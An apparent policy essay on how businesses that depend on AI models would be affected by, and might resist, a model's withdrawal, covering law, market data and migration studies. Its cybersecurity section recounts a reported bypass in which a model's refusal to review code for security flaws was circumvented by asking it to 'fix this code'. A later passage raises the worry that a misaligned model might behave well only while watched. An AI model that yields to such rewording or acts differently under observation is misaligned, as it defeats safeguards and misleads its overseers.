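His figures for named companies deserve little weight. He reports a service gap of about 0.27 between Google's own applications and its rivals', on a scale from 0 to 1. With his stated values for Google, the formula gives at most about 0.08, even before subtracting the lost API revenue. He describes these figures as illustrations, and the basic trade-off does not depend on them.

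The larger omission is competition among providers. Besanson defends assuming a single provider by arguing that many firms are tied to one in practice. But in his equations, η combines developers that close down, switch providers or send part of their traffic elsewhere. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting resistance, because developers that switch providers stay in business. The analysis also leaves out the possibility that several providers would worsen their terms together, or that customers would campaign.

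A withdrawal also differs from the squeeze because it takes the model away from the provider's own applications, whereas a provider that gives rivals worse service does so to gain their users. Besanson's analysis therefore helps predict who would win a dispute between a provider and its customers, but it gives little reason to think a provider would choose to withdraw a profitable model.

### Why the two reasons pull apart

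If a firm can switch models at no cost, its provider cannot push its profit below what it would earn elsewhere, because the firm would leave. Besanson acknowledges this when he writes that gateways and similar software weaken the incentive to mistreat customers. So the more convincing Nadella's claim that models are substitutable becomes, the less often we should expect providers to squeeze their customers. If providers do manage to squeeze firms that rely on them, or ruin them by cutting them off, those firms' models were not easy to replace.

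The two reasons can still support the same prediction if they apply to different firms. Firms that can switch models have little motive to resist a withdrawal, while those that cannot switch have a motive but little power. A provider would then be free to withdraw one of its own models.

Some firms fit neither description. A cloud company may be able to run its own products on a rival's model and still matter a great deal to the provider as a reseller or a supplier of computing power. How easily a customer can switch also depends on how many others are switching. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of business API usage at 32%. A gateway can redirect a request in a second, but if all of that demand moved at once, the remaining suppliers would have to handle nearly 50% more usage and might not have enough computers.

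### When there is nowhere to go, or the provider is an ally

Customers can't switch to a competing model if all similar models are withdrawn together, and the similarity that makes switching easy may also make such a withdrawal more likely. If competing models have almost the same abilities, and one of them can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the others probably can too, or soon will. A government that removed only that model would achieve little. Misalignment may instead come from the way one company trained one model, in which case a rival's model could be a safe replacement.

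Businesses with little market power over their AI providers may still have political influence. In a June 2026 essay, Nadella warned that if only a few models captured all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Battelle (2026) remarks in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* that Nadella's proposed remedy would conveniently have firms rely on companies like Microsoft. Still, the warning shows how businesses that fear their providers might turn to governments for help.

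Businesses built on a model may have more influence when they side with the provider against a government that has ordered the model's withdrawal than when they oppose the provider itself. A small company that sells software to hospitals could not force the provider to keep the model, but in this case the provider already wants to keep it. The company can tell a legislator which hospital services will stop as soon as the model is withdrawn, and the legislator may believe the company more readily than the provider.

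The provider's power over its customers could help it build this alliance. It can offer faster service or early access to firms that support it in public, and a firm that cannot leave will hesitate to refuse. Besanson does not examine this possibility, but it follows from the same dependence. A determined government could still overrule the provider and its customers, because customers cannot run an API model without the provider, and the provider must obey the law or risk penalties. The alliance would have to change the government's mind or delay its decision.

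Firms that can switch easily would be harder to recruit, unless they had another stake in the outcome. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in a single quarter of 2026. Even if every Microsoft product ran as well on another company's models, a ban on Anthropic's models could reduce the value of that investment.

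## The view that continued access deserves protection

Some people who object to the withdrawal of a model believe that customers are right to resist it. They usually complain that a government or provider has removed a model without showing that it is dangerous, without warning, or for reasons unrelated to safety. They rarely argue that a dangerous model should stay in service. When their complaint is justified, the customers' resistance is a useful check on whoever has the power to withdraw the model.

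### Harm to bystanders

An abrupt withdrawal can hurt people who had no part in the dispute. In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), AI Village argued that this was true of the people who defend computer networks. The group, which tests the safeguards of AI models, helped draft an open letter against the US export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. It pointed out that attackers now exploit software flaws ever sooner after someone reports them, and that many independent developers need AI coding agents to repair the flaws in time. It concluded that removing the models "does more to harm the cybersecurity of U.S. persons and infrastructure" than to protect them.

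Defenders and attackers also need much the same skill from a model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays security expert Katie Moussouris's account of the bypass that led to the order. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues, so researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. Repairing security flaws is one of the most valuable things a coding model does, and a government that bans every model able to do it takes that ability away from defenders as well as attackers.

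Another security expert, the startup founder Zack Korman, objects in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. That objection does not apply to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public.

A model's withdrawal could also harm bystanders such as patients. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose which scans a doctor should see first. If the model suddenly becomes unavailable, urgent cases go back into the ordinary queue until the hospital finds a replacement or more staff.

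Whether such users should keep access depends on what is wrong with the model. If the danger is that criminals will misuse it, a government can let hospitals and vetted security teams keep using it while cutting off everyone else. If the model is misaligned, those same users have the weakest claim to an exemption, because a hospital or a team with access to critical networks is among the worst places to leave it running.

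### Reliance interests

People who arrange their affairs around a government policy stand to lose if the government changes it. American lawyers call these stakes reliance interests, and US agencies must normally weigh serious ones before reversing a policy.

The best-known recent case is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). It concerned DACA, a 2012 programme that gave people brought to the United States as children renewable two-year protection from deportation and permission to work. In 2017, the department decided to end the programme. The US Supreme Court ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not considered how people had relied on DACA.

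The employers in the case are the nearest equivalent to downstream businesses. They had hired and trained people who depended on DACA, although the program was not meant for employers. A group of 143 businesses estimated that replacing those workers would cost $6.3 billion. The Court called such concerns noteworthy but "not necessarily dispositive", so the department could still have decided that other interests outweighed them. It could also have softened the change, for example by setting later end dates for people partway through a degree or medical treatment. Margulies (2020), in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, describes the ruling as "about process, not outcomes". By the same logic, an agency that wanted a model withdrawn would have to consider whether hospitals needed three more weeks, but it could decide that they did not.

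Even this modest protection would often not help a downstream business. It binds only agencies, so it gives customers no claim against a provider that retires its own model. It also applies only when an agency changes its position, and an agency that has never approved a model may have no position to change.

The US Supreme Court set a high standard for serious reliance in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had refused to authorise flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes, and two manufacturers said its earlier guidance had led them to expect more lenient treatment. The Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. It contrasted the manufacturers with an industry that had relied on one policy for decades. Most businesses built on foundation models are only a few years old,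 and a startup that assumed regulators would leave its model alone seems to be in much the same position as the e-cigarette manufacturers.

The strength of a firm's claim also depends on what it was told in advance. In the DACA case, the Court accepted that the programme's disclaimers were relevant to how strong anyone's reliance was. A firm's claim is similarly weaker if it signed terms allowing its provider to suspend the service.

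Export controls raise a further obstacle. *Administrative procedure* (2024), the U.S. Code section on these controls, exempts most decisions from the general law that let courts review the end of DACA. The duty to weigh reliance would therefore not ordinarily apply to an order like the one of June 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig described as the first known use of its kind of export-control powers.

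### Investment under unpredictable rules

Businesses may also stop building on models if they cannot predict which ones a government will remove. Suppose a firm would have to spend $1 million fitting a product to a model and expects the product to earn $1.3 million. If there is a one-in-four chance that the government will remove the model before the product earns anything, the expected revenue falls to $975,000, which is less than the firm would spend, so it does better not to build.

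AI Village's complaint about the June order shows where such uncertainty might come from. Determined attackers can get around the safeguards of any current model, so a standard of perfect resistance would be "impossible to apply consistently". Officials who enforced it could ban whichever model they liked, and no provider could rule out a ban by improving its safeguards. Anthropic likewise warned in its statement that applying the order's standard across the industry would stop new releases.

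The argument supports predictable removal more than continued access. If a model is likely to prove dangerous, it is good that firms hesitate to build on it. Some of the lost investment would have gone into fitting products to a single model, and firms might respond by making their products easier to move to another. There is little sign so far of a general retreat from building on models. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that payments for access to models grew rapidly in 2025, the year Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf.

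### Withdrawal as a weapon

A government could use a safety order to punish a company it dislikes. One warning sign would be an order that targets one company's model for an ability its rivals' models also have. Anthropic said the June order did this, although it called the order a misunderstanding and did not allege favouritism. Customers had no good way to judge the order because, according to Anthropic, the government had given no specific details of its concern.

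Providers that compete with their customers have a motive to cut off their access. In *AI Neutrality*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) write that a dominant provider can use "a kill switch" against customers that become competitors. They call this "an existential risk for startups". Their main example is Windsurf, which lost access to Anthropic's models after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic did not claim a safety reason, but a provider that wanted to hide its motive could easily invent one.

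Such suspicion makes real emergencies harder to handle. If customers have seen one withdrawal that looked like a pretext, they will be slower to believe the next warning, even if it is true.

### Due process before a recall

Anthropic and AI Village both accept that governments may regulate models, and Anthropic also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asks for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

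With a published standard, providers would know in advance which test results lead to a recall. Notice would give the provider, and preferably its customers, written reasons they could check. Time to repair would let the provider block a newly found bypass before losing the whole model. The government would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, such as disabling one function or limiting the model to vetted users.

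American law contains something like the last requirement. In the DACA ruling, the Court relied on an older case about a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had scrapped the entire rule, although its reasons counted only against the seatbelts, and the Court held that it should have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency with evidence against one function of a model would face a similar question about whether to restrict that function alone.

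These steps suit misuse better than misalignment. A provider can often fix a known bypass and show that the fix works, but it may be unable to show that it has corrected misalignment. A published standard also cannot list faults that nobody has foreseen. It would need a general clause for unexpected dangers, which would restore much of the discretion the standard was meant to take from officials.

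### A duty to treat customers alike

Neutrality rules would limit providers instead of governments. Ramzanali and Rajan offer a sample bill that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, and American law later applied it to railways and telephone companies. The bill covers prices, access, speed, limits on use and the availability of model versions, and it counts the provider's own applications as customers. Providers could still sell faster service at a higher price, but they could not give their affiliates priority access to scarce computing power, use a customer's private business information to compete with it, or charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once.

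The ban on switching charges would probably weaken resistance to a withdrawal. The rest of the bill would not stop a provider from withdrawing a model from everyone, just as an innkeeper who must accept all travellers can still close an unsafe inn.

Partial withdrawals are more difficult because customers who lose access could sue for discrimination. A provider might want to keep hospitals connected for two weeks after cutting off everyone else, or continue to use a model in its own products while it investigates a fault. If sued, it could answer that hospitals are in a different situation or that its reasons were sound, but the threat of a lawsuit might lead it to withdraw the model from everyone or not at all.

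Ramzanali and Rajan propose exceptions for unlawful activity, foreign adversaries and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Their bill would also let providers obey the law, including a lawful recall order. No exception mentions a model that is itself misaligned. The security clause needs redrafting because, read literally, it frees providers from any duty to protect against malicious activity, though it is evidently meant to let them provide that protection.

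In their Brookings article, Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a similar duty in less detail. They would bar "unjust discrimination in pricing, speed, or quality of service" and stop providers from cutting off a customer for competing with them elsewhere. They mention no safety exception, so a provider that cut off one customer for safety reasons would have to argue that its decision was not unjust.

### A right to compute

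The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects users against state and local government restrictions. Any restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources", which include machine learning, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include action against fraud and harmful deepfakes. The list does not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would probably accept preventing either as a compelling interest.

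The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, says such a law "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, adds that the law would not protect bad actors. The shift in the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as when a model is suspected of being misaligned.

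For now, the Act would protect few downstream businesses from a withdrawal. It does not bind providers or override federal law, so neither a provider's own decision to withdraw a model nor an order like that of June 2026 would breach it. It also covers only restrictions on use by a resource's "owner or invitees". A company running an open-weight model on its own computers clearly qualifies, but a customer sending requests to a provider's computers would have to argue that it is an invitee.

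Legislators also changed what the bill said about switching AI off. An earlier title, still shown in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), referred to shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The final text requires only that operators write a risk management policy, which they may do after putting the system into use. New Hampshire considered a similar right, but its bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* page.

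### The cost of delay

Each of these protections takes time, and a dangerous model can do harm in the meantime. If the law gave a provider a week's notice, a month for repairs and two weeks for a hearing, the model would stay in service for more than seven weeks after officials had decided it was dangerous. Written reasons could also show other people how to get around the model's safeguards.

Court cases can take far longer. The FDA rejected the two e-cigarette manufacturers' applications in 2021. A court first suspended the rejections, then a panel of its judges upheld them, and then a larger group of its judges overturned them. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent the case back for another decision.

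Defenders of due process can reply that a government may act first and justify itself afterwards, as long as the emergency power is narrow and the review is quick. An older export law in the U.S. Code (2000) worked roughly this way. A company could appeal a temporary order denying it the right to export. An administrative law judge had 10 working days to recommend whether to uphold the order, and the Secretary of Commerce had five more to decide. The order could stand only if there was reason to believe that the public interest required it to prevent an imminent violation.

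Applied to AI, this would take a suspect model out of service at once and give its provider a decision about three weeks after it appealed. But a startup whose only product depends on the model may lose its customers in those three weeks, even if the provider wins. The government could promise compensation for mistaken orders, although officials worried about the cost might then hesitate in a real emergency.

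A quick review also works only if the reviewers can find out whether the model is dangerous. Fifteen working days may be enough to test whether a bypass works, but they are unlikely to be enough to establish whether a model behaves well only when it is being watched. The reviewers would then have to decide who bears the burden of proof. A misaligned model could return to service if the government has to prove the danger and can't do so in time, but requiring the provider to prove safety could turn a temporary suspension into a permanent ban on a harmless model.

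## How many businesses depend on AI models, and how deeply

Whether customers could delay a withdrawal depends partly on how many there are and how much each would lose. Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about 20% to 90%, mostly because they count different things. None of them shows how many firms would struggle if a model were withdrawn.

### Four kinds of dependence

An accountancy firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot uses AI, and so does an insurer that pays for API access to a model to sort its incoming claims. LexisNexis depends on models more directly, because its product calls one when a lawyer asks a question. A startup that sells only an AI coding assistant would have no product without a model.

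If its model were withdrawn, the accountancy firm could buy a different subscription the same day. The insurer would have a backlog and might complain. LexisNexis would have to explain to paying customers why part of its product had stopped working, and it has the lawyers and money to contest the withdrawal. The startup would be desperate, but it might have only ten employees and a few months' cash.

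Companies like LexisNexis and the largest API customers probably matter most politically, because they have a reason to resist a withdrawal and the means to do it. Startups that would fail matter if there are many of them or if wealthy investors speak up for them. Firms whose staff only use a chatbot are probably the largest group and the least likely to resist, although a provider could cite their number to a legislator. A hospital that pays for API access is an exception to this ranking, because legislators would listen to it out of concern for its patients.

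### What official surveys count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, a technology news site, later quoted a figure of 22%.

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked a narrower question, about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share of businesses answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% shortly before the change, according to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group. He points out that a business that needs AI to make what it sells uses it differently from one that has only automated its customer service. The old question came closer to identifying the firms that would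 lose revenue if a model were withdrawn.

Some extra questions in the same survey give a rough idea of how deeply firms depend on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing, strategy, and IT were the most common, while production and distribution were among the least common. About 117,000 businesses answered, a tenth of those asked, so the results could be off if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employment raises the share of users from 18% to 32%.

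The *Microstructure* paper also reports that AI had reduced employment in only 2% of firms. So it seems that at the beginning of 2026 most firms still had the people who could do the work by hand. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the worry that companies will lose these people.

The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, counts technologies such as speech-to-text as AI, and these do not always need a foundation model. Its figure for 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was already 7.7%.

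The estimate of nine in ten comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their employers, and 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey counted an employer as a user if it regularly used AI in at least one function. The estimate is reasonable for large companies but a poor guide to businesses in general.

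### What companies pay

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of customers of Ramp, which issues company cards and pays bills for US businesses, paid for an AI product in October 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) notes that the data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software.

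The amount firms spend on AI is a better guide to their dependence than the share of firms that pay for it. Kharazian puts the median firm's AI spending in October at $16.32 per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) compared an earlier median of $11.38 to the price of one seat on a business chatbot subscription. The typical paying firm is therefore far more like the accountancy firm than like LexisNexis.

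At the other end, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee, over 600 times as much. Kharazian says that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If he means 1% of Ramp's sample of more than 85,000 businesses, that is about 850 firms. Olson's argument that scattered losers struggle to organise applies less well to a group this small, especially when many of its members share investors.

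However, a company can have a large AI bill even if its product would keep working without the model. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Kharazian attributes their large share to coding agents. Software those agents had already finished would keep running after a withdrawal, so many of the biggest spenders would see development slow before they lost sales. They would still be angry, but they would have time to look for another model.

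Customer support may be more exposed, because chatbots that answer customers stop working as soon as the model is withdrawn. Its share of the same spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks these chatbots may be the reason.

### What providers know about their customers

Anthropic (2025) counted over 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, reports more than 11,900 customers in 2026 that each generated at least $100,000, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* mentions more than 1,000 that were spending over $1 million. These counts come from different dates, so they do not give exact proportions, but most business customers are clearly small spenders.

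Anthropic's share prospectus shows how much the company has depended on a few customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $552 million apiece. Many other large customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. A customer that provides that much revenue and is free to leave has real bargaining power, which most downstream businesses lack.

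That power has probably shrunk. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a customer still spending $552 million a year would now account for less than 1% of its revenue. The two customers may also have grown, however. Investors have guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both of which also offer rival providers' models.

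Filings by AI companies' customers rarely show how much revenue depends on a model. Companies listed in the United States must disclose the main risks to their business, but they usually describe those risks without estimating the revenue at stake. Most startups built on a model are private and don't publish such disclosures.

Usage data can show what businesses do with a model, but not how many businesses use it, because one busy customer may produce millions of conversations. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) samples anonymised conversations from its chatbot and its own API, and has Claude answer questions about each one, such as how complex the task was and how much freedom the model had. The sample leaves out access sold through cloud companies.

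OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, publishes the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that providers charge for) that pass through it. Agents now generate 80% of these tokens, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), and agent traffic has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February. So a growing share of model use happens without a person waiting for the output who would notice straight away if it stopped.

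OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, and they favour cheap ones. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found that six models accounted for 80% of the volume he could identify in one week of August, at a fortieth of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5. He notes that the data exclude requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

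### Two widely repeated figures

Companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, according to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). About $19 billion went on applications, such as coding tools and business versions of ChatGPT. Another $12.5 billion, a third of the total, went on model APIs, and the rest on training and data infrastructure. Ramzanali and Wheeler credit Menlo with a narrower claim, that payments for access to models came to over $37 billion.

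Some of the money spent on applications also goes to the model providers, who either sell the application themselves or charge its maker for API access. The total may count those API fees twice, but it leaves out models served through the large cloud companies and AI features added to existing software, so the true cost of model access could be higher than $12.5 billion.

Menlo combined a survey with a model of the market. According to Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, the survey covered 495 US technology decision-makers, who identified the budget items they considered generative AI. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if the market looks large.

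Menlo Ventures has since put spending at $33 billion for 2025 and $177 billion by September 2026. The new series covers only spending on deployment. This probably explains why its 2025 figure is $4 billion lower than the earlier report's, which included $4 billion for training infrastructure. Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40% to 55% over the year, so losing it would disrupt more than half of the API market by value, though not necessarily half of the firms in it.

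Ramzanali and Wheeler also report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 cohort of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, were built around AI, nearly all of them on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They name no source, but the figure is plausible, given that 80% of the venture-backed businesses in Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) paid for AI. However, the cohort is a small group of very young companies, chosen by investors who were looking for AI startups. Many will change their product or close within a few years whatever happens to the models. Relying on one of three providers is also a much weaker dependence than relying on a particular one.

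### Hidden dependence

A firm can also rely on a model through software it buys, without knowing that the model is there. Suppose a dental clinic pays for a booking system whose maker uses a model to answer the clinic's phone. If the model were withdrawn, the clinic's calls would go unanswered. Yet the clinic would truthfully tell the Census Bureau that, as far as it knows, it does not use AI, and Ramp would see only a payment to a booking company.

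This kind of dependence is probably common, since most companies buy their AI ready-made. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications in 2025 and built the rest, while the split was nearly even in 2024. These figures cover only purchases that buyers recognised as AI.

In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that a third of the AI uses at the firms they surveyed came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. Of the firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of outside suppliers' models. The three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named. The survey is two years old, and firms could report only the suppliers they knew about.

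Hidden dependence can also make a firm's risks look more spread out than they are. If a clinic buys its booking, billing and record-keeping software from three companies that all use the same model, withdrawing that model could disrupt all three systems at once. A government deciding whether to withdraw the model would have no list of such clinics, and would learn about them from their complaints after the withdrawal.

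### An estimate for the United States

No one has counted the firms that would lose most of their revenue without AI models, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. The table starts with the roughly 6 million US firms that have employees and takes a share of them at each step. Several of those shares are guesses.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with employees | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 | Approximate count |
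| Use AI in a business function | 18%: 1,080,000 | 20%: 1,200,000 | 22%: 1,320,000 | Census survey |
| Pay for API access | 3%: 32,000 | 6.4%: 77,000 | 15%: 198,000 | Middle: Ramp, as a stand-in. Low and high: guesses |
| Have a product that calls a model | 25%: 8,100 | 40%: 31,000 | 60%: 119,000 | Guesses |
| Would lose most of their revenue | 10%: 810 | 20%: 6,100 | 30%: 36,000 | Guesses |

The estimate ranges from 800 to 36,000 firms, with a middle value of about 6,000, or one employer in a thousand. The range is wide because three of the four shares are uncertain, and their errors multiply.

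Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that 6.4% of AI-buying businesses pay for routing platforms such as OpenRouter. A company that uses one is almost certainly sending requests to models from its own software. As an estimate of the national share of AI-buying businesses that do this, the figure is biased downward because most API customers buy directly from a provider, and upward because Ramp's customers include many technology startups. Ramp has tracked API spending separately from subscriptions since June 2026, so it could replace this estimate with a direct count.

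The estimate leaves out one-person businesses and firms whose dependence is hidden. It also assumes that a whole class of models is withdrawn. Far fewer firms would lose most of their revenue if only one model or provider became unavailable.

Few of the 6,000 would be large. Tully and colleagues counted about 50 AI products, including the providers' own APIs, with more than $100 million in yearly revenue at the end of 2025. The number must have risen since, but the firms with the most to lose are still likely to be mostly small startups. They could send legislators many complaints, but there are too few of them for their failure to do much damage to the national economy. Most of the economic harm from a class-level withdrawal would fall on the much larger number of companies that would survive but work more slowly or stop offering some services.

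### Measuring depth

Three numbers would describe a firm's dependence better than whether it uses AI. One is the share of its revenue that comes from products or operations that need the model. Another is how many hours the firm can keep serving customers after the model stops. The last is how many days it would take to restore the service on a different model. Together they give a rough figure for the sales a firm would lose:

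lost revenue = R × f × (d − h/24) / 365

Here R is yearly revenue, f is the share of that revenue that depends on the model, d is the number of days to restore the service, and h is the number of hours before the service stops. If the firm can restore the service before it stops, the loss is zero.

Suppose a company has $10 million in yearly revenue, 80% of which depends on the model. If its service stops two hours after the model is withdrawn, and its engineers take ten days to move it to another model, the company loses about $217,000, or 2% of a year's sales. If its staff could do the work by hand for the first five days, it would lose about half as much. But if no other model is good enough, the service never comes back, and the company loses $8 million a year. The formula gives a minimum loss because it leaves out customers who leave for good, refunds and the cost of the engineers' time.

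The Census Bureau, Eurostat and Ramp collect none of these three numbers. The nearest official measure is the Bureau's count of the business functions in which a firm uses AI, but a firm could use AI in only one function and still depend on it for every sale. Ramp's figure for spending per employee can overstate dependence, because it can be high at a company whose product would keep running without AI.

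European financial firms come closest to documenting how deeply they depend on AI models. EU rules require them to record how quickly they need to recover each function that relies on an outside technology supplier, and how easily they could replace that supplier. These entries are the firms' own targets and judgements, and they go to supervisors, not to the public. After an outage, AI providers can also see how fast each customer's requests return and whether some never do, but they can't see what the customer earned or lost in the meantime.

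## How easily a firm can replace one model with another

How much a firm loses in a withdrawal depends largely on how quickly it can find another model and how much worse that model is. Some companies have moved most of their work to a different provider within about two months. Others keep paying several times the price of a cheaper model. Most of the evidence comes from firms that moved to save money or had notice that a model would be retired, so it probably understates how hard a sudden withdrawal would be.

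### A company that changed provider

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 staff, sells an AI assistant that manages email and calendars. It used to spend more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In June 2026 its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he said was ten times cheaper.

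*Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by Lindy engineer Škvorc, gives a narrower account. Lindy moved "most" of the traffic for which it chooses the model, and costs on that traffic fell by about 90%. Claude still runs when a user selects it or a task needs a more capable model. Lindy therefore moved the work that a cheaper model could do well enough, which is easier than replacing Claude altogether.

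Replacing the model took Lindy more work than changing its name in the software. Lindy first replayed real tasks through several candidates and adjusted its prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched the old model's. It then switched a small share of users, including its own staff, to see whether they kept using the product. Škvorc recommends collecting at least a few weeks of such data. Another model, Kimi K2.5, had passed the replayed tasks but failed with real users, one of whom felt the assistant had had brain surgery overnight. Even the same model could score differently depending on which company hosted it.

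If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude without notice, Lindy could have switched the same day, but it would have had to test the replacement on all its customers at once. A bad choice like Kimi K2.5 would have affected everyone. Crivello does not seem to regard Lindy's move away from Claude as final, since he said he would return if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*.

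### Moves that a retirement forced

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) is the largest study of forced moves between models. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He matched 5,139 changes to an official retirement, and two people checked a sample of 300 by hand.

Most of the changes were small. The median one touched two files and added 14 lines of code, but the amount depended heavily on what the software did:

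| Type of application | Median lines added |
|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 6 |
| Uses agents or tools | 63 |
| Searches a store of documents | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 693 |

Counts of lines of code leave out the time spent on testing, which was most of the work at Lindy. They still suggest that replacing a lost model takes little work in a simple application but substantial work in one that uses a fine-tuned model.

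Where the programmers named the new model, only 8% had moved to a different provider. Around 70% stayed with the provider that had retired their model, usually switching to the successor it recommended, and 16% kept that provider but added a second. The study is therefore good evidence about the withdrawal of individual models but weak evidence about the loss of a whole provider.

Kim also estimates that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. Not all of those projects had stopped working, and the checkers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to live software. Longer notice made a large difference. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 89% of moves away from its models were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service withdrawn with a year's notice. Projects that already had software for switching between providers were barely more likely to move on time. Some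 failures went unnoticed because the software hid the error, as in one breed-identification application that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Many of these projects have no paying customers, so businesses would probably act sooner. But the search could not find projects whose owners gave up instead of migrating, so a retirement may do more damage than the results suggest.

A large company can switch models more carefully. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose new models for a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. People judged a limited number of answers, and the team used those judgements to correct the automatic scores for the rest. It compared the candidates on accuracy, style and how often they refused to answer, and found suitable replacements.

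### What breaks when prompts and agents move

Experiments on moving prompts between models give mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts that software had tuned for one model to solve chess puzzles and tested them unchanged on other models. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev improved the results of all seven others. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite had helped its own model more than any other prompt did, but it worsened the results of five others.

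*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar test on 400 language-reasoning questions. A prompt tuned for one model lowered another model's accuracy by an average of 1.4% from its ordinary results and left about 90% of its answers unchanged. A firm that had spent months improving its prompts could therefore lose that improvement when it switched models, without any obvious failure.

It is hard to predict which prompts will work well on another model, so a firm would have to test its own. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what each model needed, then tried the shorter prompts on other models. The other models averaged 96.7% accuracy with prompts shortened for a small Gemma model, but did less well with prompts shortened for a Qwen model eight times as large.

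The software around an agent can also remain useful when the model is replaced. *HarnessNet* (2026) developed such software for household tasks in a text simulation, using one small Qwen model, and then swapped in two other models. Without the software, both failed most of the tasks. With it, a close relative of the original Qwen model completed 50% of them, and a model from a different family, Gemma, completed 69%. These were small models in a single simulated setting, so the result may not apply to an agent that works inside a bank's systems.

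An agent's memory needs more care. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old memory, completely rebuilding the search indexes, and keeping the original records. A firm that kept only the old model's summaries would have nothing to rebuild from if the new model misread them.

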